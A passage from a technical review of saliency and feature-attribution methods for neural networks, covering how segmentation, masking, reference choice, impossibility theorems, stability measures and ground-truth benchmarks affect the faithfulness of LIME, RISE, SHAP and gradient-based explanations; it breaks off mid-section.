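LIME can only score the image regions it is given. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared several segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that LIME selected very different parts depending on the algorithm. Quickshift, a common default, agreed least with the areas a person had marked, although that comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness to the model.

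Telnoff, Boros and colleagues measured the effect on stability in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026). They trained a ResNet-50 to sort scanned documents into 16 types and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They ran LIME repeatedly on each page with new random masks, filling hidden regions with black, and calculated the rank correlation between runs. Some segmentations used boxes around the text, found with character-recognition software.

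| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and a 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and a 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the stability partly to regions that match the structure of the document, but the number of regions probably matters more. The most stable segmentation was a plain 4×4 grid, which ignores the text, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes made the maps less stable than those from SLIC. With the 4×4 grid, LIME has only 16 coefficients to estimate, using as many masks as it does for the other segmentations.

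Stability also does not guarantee that the linear model is accurate. With text boxes only, the model explained about 56% of the variation in the network's output, compared with 39% for Quickshift and 22% for SLIC. The text boxes also did better on insertion and deletion, though both scores mask regions much as LIME does.

The choice of regions can hide a real fault in a classifier. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes specific to one document type, and earlier studies found that classifiers rely on them as a shortcut. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC placed it among the top five regions only five times, and on the other ten its average rank was about 39. SLIC tends to merge the small code with the surrounding background, which dilutes its score. The comparison somewhat favors text boxes, because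 Telnoff and colleagues selected the pages on which text boxes had found the code, but it shows that a developer using the common SLIC superpixels could easily miss the shortcut.

### How many masks RISE needs

RISE's averages are noisy too, although it doesn't fit a linear model. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used 32,768 masks per run, about four times the 8,000 in the original RISE paper. Only 389 photographs gave three maps close enough to count as the same. That number depends on a rather arbitrary limit. They set the limit at the peak of the distribution of distances between maps, so many photographs were bound to exceed it.

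Their example of a failure is a picture of several goldfish. With half of the image hidden, at least one fish is nearly always visible, so the class probability stays high under almost every mask. The RISE formula shows why this is a problem. If the output were the same value c for every mask, each pixel's score would be

c · (share of masks in which the pixel is visible) / p

where p is the chance that a pixel is visible. The scores should all equal c, but the share varies by chance. With p = 0.5 and 8,000 masks, the typical deviation is about 1% of c. If the real differences between pixels are no larger than that, stretching the map to full brightness turns the noise into a convincing heatmap. Hiding 90% of the image made the goldfish maps converge, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768. Brunke and colleagues found no general rule for choosing these settings in advance.

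### Black patches and crossword puzzles

Even with unlimited masks, a map describes how the network responds to masked images, which may be unlike anything in its training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Saachi Jain and colleagues blacked out random 16×16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more patches, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least salient patches first, so the lost content can't explain all of the change.

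This affects LIME directly, because if hiding any patch pushes the prediction towards "crossword puzzle", the drop in the original class is weak evidence of what the patch contained. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. For the ResNet-50, the agreement was only slightly better than between random rankings. When they removed the top-ranked patches to see how fast the predictions changed, the network's own LIME maps did about as well as random maps or maps made for a different network.

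A vision transformer removes the need for a fill colour. It turns each patch of the image into a token that records the patch's position, and processes the tokens as a set, so the researchers can remove a patch by dropping its token. A convolutional network can't do this because its filters slide across a complete grid of pixels. With dropped tokens, the transformer kept its original prediction much longer, and when the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. The transformer's LIME maps were also better than the random maps and those made for other networks.

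LIME maps for this transformer necessarily agree perfectly across fill colours, because there is no fill. Comparing the maps with those for other networks is a more informative test. The benefit comes partly from the architecture, since the transformer was less biased than the ResNet even when its patches were blacked out, though dropping the tokens worked better.

Training the ResNet-50 on images with half of their patches missing also reduced its bias, and its own maps then did best in the removal test. The same training changed little for the transformer, which suggests that it already handled missing tokens reasonably well. Developers who have to explain an existing convolutional network can't use either remedy without changing it.

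### Neutral images that are not neutral

A common rule is to choose a replacement image for which the network gives the class a probability near zero. Brunke and colleagues tested RISE with black, grey, white and strongly blurred replacements, and with the colour that becomes zero after the network's usual preprocessing. In their examples, the maps changed a good deal with the replacement. The map for one photograph highlighted more of the people with one replacement than with another. The map for a picture of a bird highlighted the left wing with one replacement and the feet with another.

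The choice of replacement for deleted pixels could also reverse a comparison between methods. In a test that deleted pixels from a picture of a flamingo in order of saliency, RISE beat Grad-CAM with one replacement and lost with another. These are selected examples and don't show how often this happens.

The rule fails because it is based on the replacement image alone, while the methods mix that image with the photograph. A model may assign "flamingo" a probability of zero for an all-black picture, but black squares on a flamingo photograph can still affect its prediction. They can suggest a crossword puzzle, or cover a background that was lowering the score for "flamingo".

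### Predictions that training never shaped

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain more precisely why unfamiliar inputs are a problem. People expect a saliency score to reflect what the model learned from data, but the output on a masked input may depend on the random starting weights and the training settings. Hooker and colleagues had argued that, when accuracy falls after features are removed, nobody can tell whether lost information or the unfamiliar input is responsible. Hase and colleagues reply that this is not ambiguous for one trained model, because replacing the features changed the output.

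Their example is BERT, trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To score a word, a method replaces it with BERT's mask token and compares the two predictions. The mask token never occurs in this training data, so the data doesn't determine what the model predicts for it. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different seeds, both give "dreadful" a 95% chance of being negative. If one gives the mask token 50% and the other 90%, the word's score is 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, even though both learned the same thing about the word.

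Hase and colleagues propose training the model on masked inputs. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points on average. On masked texts, accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of what replaced the removed tokens made almost no difference. Without this training, the best options were the mask token and blocking the model's attention to the removed tokens. Filling the gaps with words from a language model was often more than ten points worse than the best option, perhaps because a plausible word can change the meaning of a sentence.

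Training on masked texts also changed the scores used to judge explanations. Hase and colleagues searched at random for the words whose removal most lowered a model's confidence on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. The average drop was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained on masked texts. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs make high scores easier to reach. The retrained models may also make better use of the words that remain.

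A model trained this way learns to predict the label from whatever words are visible, so its output on a masked text has a definite meaning. But the main experiments measure accuracy on masked texts instead of whether saliency maps agree better between seeds, though the latter would test the original complaint more directly. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee this training removes the seed's influence.

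Masked inputs are often recognisably different from real ones, so someone can deliberately build a model that behaves differently on them. Sarpong and Commey count adversarial manipulation among the known failures of saliency methods.

### Two meanings of a missing feature in SHAP

SHAP needs an output v(S) for every set S of present features. Sarpong and Commey describe two main ways to define it. The interventional version replaces the absent features with reference values, regardless of the values of the present features. The conditional version averages the output over inputs that are realistic given the present features. The two versions agree if the features are independent but generally differ otherwise.

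Suppose a model computes f(x) = 4·x1, x2 always equals x1 in the data, both features average zero, and the input is (1, 1).

| Version | v(none) | v(x1) | v(x2) | v(both) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, reference (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The interventional scores describe the formula correctly, but they use the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. The conditional scores avoid such inputs, but they give x2 half of the credit because knowing x2 reveals x1, even though the formula ignores x2. Training on masked inputs moves a model towards the conditional version, so it can have the same side effect.

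### Complete, linear and no better than guessing

The criticisms so far concern how researchers choose masks and replacements. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that remains even if SHAP is computed exactly with a sensible reference. It applies to any method with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have:

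- **Complete:** the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the reference inputs.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

For such a sum, the two properties leave only one possible score:

scoreⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the reference inputs

The score uses the value of fⱼ at xⱼ, but not whether fⱼ is rising or falling there. It also depends on the output at the reference, which may be far from xⱼ.

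The four models below each have one feature, with the input x = 1 and the reference 0. Each model is linear from 0 to 0.9 and linear from 0.9 to 1.1.

| Model | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Near x = 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | rises | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | falls | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | rises | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | falls | 1 |

A user who sees a score of 1 can't tell whether increasing the feature would raise the output, as in model C, or lower it, as in model D. A score of 0 doesn't mean the feature has no effect, since models A and B both respond to it. Occlusion gives the same scores here, so it has the same weakness, although it isn't complete in general.

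Suppose the user answers "rises" with probability q after seeing a score of 0. The answer is right with probability q for model A and 1 − q for model B, so the two probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the score. The theorem extends this to many features and to any two kinds of behaviour near x:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the worst-case chance of a correct answer when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is the same chance when the second is. The proof requires that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood of x and that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions like those in the table. ReLU networks meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and for linear models the scores do reveal the direction.

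SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's properties, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### From the worst case to trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the models f(x) = a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time if the reference values of xⁿ average between 0.5 and 1. This is true if the reference values of x average zero, a condition missing from the statement. With a single reference of 0.8 and n = 2, the signs differ only about 2% of the time, so the error depends heavily on the choice of reference.

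The experiments used networks trained on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. For changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, each method was used to predict whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though LIME sampled noisy copies of the input here instead of masked ones.

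On images, every method performed close to chance. This is weaker evidence against SHAP, because the questions were about single pixels, while the researchers approximated SHAP by hiding groups of pixels. People also rarely use a heatmap to predict the effect of slightly changing one pixel.

### Whether the methods promised an answer

Defenders can reply that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were never meant to predict the effect of a change. They divide the difference between the output at x and the output at the reference among the features. In models A and B that difference is zero, so zero is the correct score. Similarly, in the investment example, the investment that supplied most of the final sum is not the best place for the next dollar. Sarpong and Commey also insist that scores have meaning only relative to the chosen reference and other assumptions, and that the effect of intervening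 on a feature is a separate question.

The reply successfully defends the mathematics, but people do use the scores to answer the other question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

The theorem doesn't quite cover that case, because a criterion is either applied or not, while the proof concerns features that can take many values. The inference can still fail for another reason. Suppose applying either of two criteria alone raises the result from 0 to 1, but applying both returns it to 0. Each criterion adds 1 when applied first and subtracts 1 when applied second, which averages to a Shapley value of zero. But dropping either one from the full set changes the result by 1.

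Someone who wants to know the effect of a change can make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and prove that it works if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect an effect of more than 1% in over 90% of cases, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach suits specific questions about a few features better than a map of a whole image.

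## Stability tests: when should a map stay the same?

Two runs of LIME can produce different maps for the same image and network, which is a fault in the method. In other stability tests, researchers change the image, or the way the data encode it, in a way that they think should not matter, and check whether the map stays the same. Most of the disagreement about these tests is over whether the change should matter.

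### Moving the data and the bias together

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, proposed a requirement they call input invariance: when the input is transformed, a saliency method should be only as sensitive to the change as the model is. Their test has three steps:

1. Add a fixed vector m to every input, so that x becomes x + m.
2. For each unit in the first layer, with weights w and bias b, change the bias to b − w·m.
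3. Map the same image with the old and the new network, and compare the maps.

Since w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b, every first-layer unit receives the same value as before. The two therefore have identical outputs and gradients, and Kindermans and colleagues argue that the networks' saliency maps should be identical too.

In the linear example, suppose both features shift by 2.

| | Original | Shifted |
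|---|---|---|
| Model | x1 + 3·x2 | x1 + 3·x2 − 8 |
| Input | (6, 1) | (8, 3) |
| Output | 9 | 9 |
| Gradient | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Gradient times input | (6, 3) | (8, 9) |

The gradient is unchanged, but gradient times input now ranks x2 first.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST with a fully connected network that takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and a copy that takes values from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3% accurate. The two networks had identical maps under the gradient and Guided Backpropagation, which use only the weights and the on-off pattern of the ReLUs, and the shift does not change either. Passing the test proves little, since Guided Backpropagation passed even though its maps barely respond to the weights of the upper layers. SmoothGrad's result matched that of the method it averaged.

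The methods that use the input's value did less well. The researchers also tried adding a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform shift:

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Changed | Changed |
| LRP | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | Same | Changed |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same |

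PatternAttribution passed because it derives its reference from how the data vary, and adding a constant does not affect that.

A shift can even produce a map of someone's choosing. To make gradient times input return the scores s, the shift has to be

m = s / (∂f/∂x) − x

In the linear example, getting the target scores (3, 30) requires a shift of (−3, 9) and a bias of −24. The input becomes (3, 10), and the output is still 9. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the target and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either reference.

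### Whether the reference should move too

When pixel values run from −1 to 0, zero means white. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference therefore compares the digit with a white image, so a fully white stroke scores zero and the attribution goes to the black background. In the linear example, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives (8, 9) after the shift. The original model gives the same scores with the reference (−2, −2), so the scores after the shift are correct, but for a different reference.

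In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) objects that shifting the data while keeping the zero reference fixed "lacks fairness". When Tan shifted the reference by the same uniform amount as the images, the map matched the original.

Theorists had already stated the requirement in this form, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call affine scale invariance in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Changing a feature's zero point or units should not affect its score, provided that the input, the reference and the model are all converted in the same way. For example, a temperature input should receive the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had proved that the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing rule, on which Integrated Gradients is based, has this property.

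Tan also reports that moving the reference did not restore the map after a cross-shaped shift, which changes pixels by different amounts. Some detail of the experiment must have caused this, because the formula gives the original scores when the reference moves by the same amounts as the features. If the features shift by 2 and 5, the bias becomes −17 and the input becomes (8, 6). With the reference moved to (2, 5), the scores are still 6 · 1 and 1 · 3.

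The black reference failed on the checkerboard because Kindermans and colleagues filled it with the single lowest value in the dataset, so it stayed uniform while every image gained a checkerboard. If they had used the dataset's lowest value at each pixel instead, the reference would have shifted with the data.

The reply holds for Integrated Gradients, as long as users choose the reference deliberately and report what it looks like. It doesn't hold for gradient times input or the basic form of LRP, which don't let users choose a reference and always compare the input with zero. Zero may represent black in one network and the average colour in another whose preprocessing subtracts the mean. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalizing the data to undo the shift would let many methods pass, but they don't regard this as a systematic way to choose a reference.

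Using only shifts as tests also favours the gradient. Suppose someone measures x2 in units a quarter of the size, so that its value rises from 1 to 4 and its weight falls from 3 to 0.75. The output is still 9. Gradient times input is still (6, 3), but the gradient changes from (1, 3) to (1, 0.75), which reverses its ranking. If the test changed units instead of zero points, the gradient would therefore fail and gradient times input would pass. This matters little for pixels, which share one unit, but much more for tables that mix ages, incomes and blood pressures.

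### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, left the network alone and changed the image. They looked for a change δ that would

maximize D(map of x, map of x + δ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε and the same predicted class

where D measures how different the maps are. They tried several ways of choosing δ:

- **Random signs:** every pixel goes up or down by ε at random. This is the control.
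- **Top-k attack:** the change reduces the share of saliency on the k pixels that originally ranked highest.
- **Mass-centre attack:** the change moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible.
- **Targeted attack:** the change moves saliency into a chosen region.

Each attack takes up to 300 small steps guided by the derivative of D. When the map is the gradient of a ReLU network, that derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the attack replaces the ReLUs with a smooth approximation during the search. The finished images are then run through the original network.

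"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested the gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, had classified correctly. It compared maps by rank correlation and by top-k overlap, the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that two maps have in common. Random changes of at most ε = 8 to each pixel value reduced the average top-1,000 overlap to less than 30% for all three methods. Attacks, which are changes designed to alter the map, had a much larger effect. In a photograph of a trailer truck, a targeted attack moved the highlighted region to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

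An overlap of 30% is well above chance. Two unrelated rankings would share only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels, since 1,000 pixels are about a fiftieth of the image. Ghorbani and colleagues also observe that random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. The evidence that maps can change in ways a viewer would notice comes from the deliberate attacks.

### Why the map can turn while the output stands still

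Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility of saliency maps partly by the number of pixels, since tiny changes to tens of thousands of pixels can add up. Their simplest example is a model f(x) = g(w·x), where g is a curved function. But the gradient of this model is always a multiple of w, so a change in x scales every score by the same factor and does not change the ranking of absolute scores. That ranking can change only if the gradient changes direction.

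Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, explain when that happens. All the inputs that give the same output form a surface, much like a contour line on a map of hills. The gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour. On a smooth, round hill, a few steps along the contour hardly change which way is uphill, but where the contour bends sharply, the uphill direction swings round. For the gradient scaled to length 1, they prove that

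change in the map ≤ largest curvature nearby × distance travelled along the surface

The proof requires smooth units. A ReLU network's surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is unbounded. For example, a single ReLU can compute f(x) = max(x1, x2) as x2 + max(0, x1 − x2). The gradient of f is (1, 0) at (1.01, 1) and (0, 1) at (1, 1.01), even though the output is 1.01 at both points.

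Their experiments went further than the earlier attacks by making the map match a picture of their choice. They minimized

‖map of x′ − target map‖² + γ · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

over the altered image x′, where γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. On VGG-16, they did this for 100 images with each of six methods, including Guided Backpropagation and LRP. A photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. In another example, the map spelled out a message announcing the manipulation. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about a thousandth.

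As a remedy, they replace each ReLU with a softplus unit when computing the map:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(β·z))

This rounds off the edge, and a smaller β makes it rounder. With β = 1, the two gradients in the example become about (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025), and the distance between the maps falls from 1.41 to 0.007. The ranking still flips, so the overlap of the top-ranked feature is zero with or without smoothing. Smoothing therefore makes the maps more stable when stability is measured by distance, but not when it is measured by this overlap.

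In the experiments, lowering β recovered the original maps for all six methods, although the proof covers only the gradient. SmoothGrad worked about as well but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. With either method, the map describes a smoothed version of the model. Equal credit for x1 and x2 summarizes the area around the edge better than (1, 0) does, but it is not the derivative of max(x1, x2) at either point.

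When Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in an Inception network with softplus units, the maps also became better at predicting how the output responds to small random changes. But the replacement changed the network itself, so this result applies only to the smoothed network.

### An unstable model or an unstable method

Both gradients of max(x1, x2) are correct. The model responds only to x1 at one point and only to x2 at the other, so a map that stayed the same would be wrong at one of them. Ghorbani and colleagues concede that the gradient works as intended at both inputs and that the network is the fragile part.

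The input-invariance test has an advantage over tests that change the image. It compares two networks that treat corresponding inputs identically, so the networks cannot be responsible for any difference between the maps. When the image changes, a difference may come from either the network or the method.

Testing the same saliency method on different networks helps to separate the method's effect on stability from the network's. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist adversarial changes. On small datasets, the resistant networks had more stable Integrated Gradients maps. On ImageNet, the results for ResNet-50 were mixed. After random changes to the image, the top-k overlap was lower on the resistant network for Integrated Gradients (0.19, against 0.26 on the ordinary network) but higher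 for DeepLIFT (0.56, against 0.29). How a network is trained clearly affects stability, but the effect differs between methods.

Unstable maps can do harm even when the network causes the instability. A doctor looking at a map wants to know which part of the scan suggests a tumour, and expects the answer to hold for a second scan that looks the same. If the answer changes, the map may accurately describe the network at one exact set of pixel values and still mislead the doctor.

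A stable map isn't necessarily faithful either. A common measure of stability is max-sensitivity, which Sarpong and Commey define as the largest distance between the map of x and the map of any input within a radius r of x. A program that highlighted the centre of every image would score a perfect zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured max-sensitivity for Integrated Gradients on ten images. It averaged 0.289 for the trained Inception network and 0.318 after they randomized every layer, so the maps were almost as stable without the trained weights.

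### Counting near misses

Kamath and colleagues object mainly to top-k overlap itself. If the top three pixels in a row are 10, 20 and 30, and a tiny change moves them to 11, 21 and 31, the overlap is zero. It would also be zero if all three had moved to the other side of the image.

Their alternative counts near misses. If S is the set of the k highest-scoring pixels before the change and T the set after it, then

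top-k overlap = |S ∩ T| / k

locality-sensitive overlap = |N(S) ∩ T| / k

where N(S) contains every pixel within w rows and w columns of a pixel in S. With w = 1, the shifted row of pixels scores a perfect 1. A companion version swaps the roles of S and T. For rank correlations, they average each score with its neighbours before ranking the pixels.

They also propose choosing top pixels that are spread out, so that they don't all fall in one small part of an object. The procedure takes the highest-scoring pixel, rules out its neighbours, then takes the highest-scoring one left, and repeats until it has k pixels.

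The new measures make the same maps look much more stable. After a top-k attack on one photograph of a flower, the ordinary overlap was 0.14. Allowing a distance of two pixels raised it to 0.40, and also using spread-out pixels raised it to 0.95. The following results are for random changes to ImageNet photographs on an ordinary ResNet-50. GradientSHAP estimates SHAP scores from gradients.

| Method | Top-k overlap | Within 3 pixels | Within 3 pixels, spread out |
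|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gradient times input | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Allowing near misses roughly doubles or triples the scores but doesn't change the methods' ranking. Only spreading out the pixels does, moving the gradient from first place to fourth.

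Much of the increase arises because the new measure gives higher scores even to unrelated maps. A distance of 3 gives each pixel a neighbourhood of 7×7, or 49 pixels. If 1,000 top pixels were scattered at random over a 227×227 image, their neighbourhoods would cover about 61% of it, so two unrelated maps would score about 0.61. The chance level for ordinary overlap is only 0.02. One way to correct for this is to divide the excess over chance by the largest possible excess. Integrated Gradients then scores about 0.25 by ordinary overlap and 0.26 by the new measure. This correction is rough, because the chance level is lower for maps whose top pixels form clusters, but it shows that a score of 0.71 means little without an unrelated map's score for comparison. Spreading out the top pixels leaves fewer gaps between their neighbourhoods and raises the chance level further, which probably explains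 much of LRP's jump from 0.25 to 0.75.

Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people who saw the maps of a flower before and after a change, without knowing which was which. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with the new measure and 30% with top-k overlap. However, they counted an answer for top-k overlap only if the person preferred the original map. They counted it for the new measure if the person saw no difference, found both maps relatable but different, or preferred the altered map. Someone who picked one of the two maps at random would have agreed with the new measure half the time.

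The objection to top-k overlap is still sound, because the measure penalizes one-pixel shifts that make no difference to someone looking at a heatmap. The objection weakens the claim that random noise ruins maps. It does less to weaken the evidence from targeted attacks, because moving the highlighted region from a truck to a cloud is a change a viewer would notice.

### Similar according to the model

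Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to take the network's own instability out of the measurement. Two images that look alike may not be alike to the network. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class for about half of the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 did so for 85%. They therefore call an image x′ similar to x only if it meets both of these conditions:

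|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

where F is the score of the predicted class before conversion to a probability. Their measure is the average distance between the map of x and the maps of such images. To find the images, they train a small image generator on about 1,500 copies of x, with extra terms in its training that control the class score and keep the predicted class the same.

Kiourti and colleagues compared the new measure with older ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, using a well-trained and a badly trained network for each. On CIFAR-10, the two networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An older sensitivity measure, based on nearby training images, ranked Integrated Gradients last on the good network but fourth on the bad one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both networks for every dataset. The researchers take this as evidence that it reveals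 weaknesses of the methods and not of the network.

That conclusion is open to doubt because a method's stability can legitimately depend on the model. On a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, while gradient times input varies with x. For f(x) = log x1 + log x2, the gradient is (1/x1, 1/x2), which varies with x, while gradient times input is always (1, 1). A measure that always ranked the two methods in the same order would be wrong about one of these models. The constant order could also reflect the size of the scores, since the measure as defined does not adjust for scale. Dividing all of a method's scores by ten would make the method look ten times as stable.

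The network's outputs for the original and generated images may not be very similar, either. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately choose a large δ, which is 5 in their examples. If a two-class network scores its chosen class 6 points above the other, a drop of 5 in that score lowers the class's probability from 99.8% to 73%. As written, the training penalty even pushes the generator towards such drops, because the penalty reaches zero only once the class score has fallen by at least δ. A faithful map could reasonably change when the network's confidence falls that much.

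Kiourti and colleagues' comparison of stability with faithfulness is more informative. For each method, they added up the scores of randomly chosen sets of pixels and correlated the totals with the change in output when they replaced those pixels with a fixed value. SmoothGrad, the second most stable method, had the lowest correlation, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less stable but had higher correlations. They ask whether greater stability means less faithfulness. The test somewhat favours Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, because they also measure contributions relative to a fixed value, whereas SmoothGrad estimates the effect of a small change.

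## Tests in which the right answer is known or assumed

A stable map can still highlight the wrong pixels. To check for this, researchers need to know which pixels the network uses. Some build the images, the labels or the network so that only certain regions can help with the prediction. Others assume that a person's outline of the object or the disease is the right answer. Both kinds of test compare a map with a mask, but only the first can measure faithfulness.

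### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random positions into pictures of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each pairing of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, 100,000 in all. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

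Yang and Kim also checked what each network used. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8% and the object network's rose slightly. The pasted object should therefore score higher in the object network's maps than in the scene network's. They compare two networks because a method that gave every pixel a score of zero would otherwise appear to ignore irrelevant objects perfectly. Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the networks.

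A graded version of the test used ten scene networks. Dogs appeared only in bamboo forests in the first network's training data, in two kinds of scene in the second's, and so on up to all ten. The more kinds of scene dogs appear in, the less a dog helps identify the scene. Removing the dog from bamboo forest pictures lowered accuracy on them from 97% to 78% for the first network, but only from 95% to 93% for the last. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in its importance across the networks. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed and always showed the dog's edges. This agrees with the result of the randomization test, and the evidence comes from trained networks tested on the kind of picture they were trained on.

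Another of Yang and Kim's tests favours the gradient. They optimized a dog-like patch so that adding it to a picture left all the class scores almost unchanged, and checked whether the patch attracted saliency. It did in over 80% of pictures for most methods, but not for Grad-CAM or the gradient. Yang and Kim question multiplying maps by the input because of this result, but they count only positive scores. Suppose the output depends on two pixels of the patch through x1 − x2, and the patch changes them from (1, 1) to (3, 3). The output stays the same. The gradient stays at (1, −1), so it passes the test. Gradient times input changes from (1, −1) to (3, −3). Its sum stays at zero, but its positive part triples. The test counts this as an error, although the two contributions did grow and cancel.

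### When the network has two cues to choose from

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* describes a similar experiment in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures classified 97% of empty backgrounds correctly. The researchers then used SSIM to compare the maps from 15 methods with two masks. The first marks the whole background evenly. The second weights the background by the method's own map of the same background without the animal. These are some of the results:

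| Method | Even mask | Mask weighted by the method's own map |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |

VarGrad moves from second-to-last place to first. The second mask favors methods that give consistent results with and without the animal, so a method that made the same error in both cases would also do well.

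Guided Backpropagation scores about as well as the gradient, although the same study found that it ignores the weights of the higher layers. Both can be true because early layers can detect the texture of bamboo.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute that the background was the right answer. They trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together. A map that highlights the dog may therefore be correct. Even a map that marks only the background is ambiguous, because it leaves a dog-shaped gap and the network may have used that outline.

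Their remedy is to make the original picture useless:

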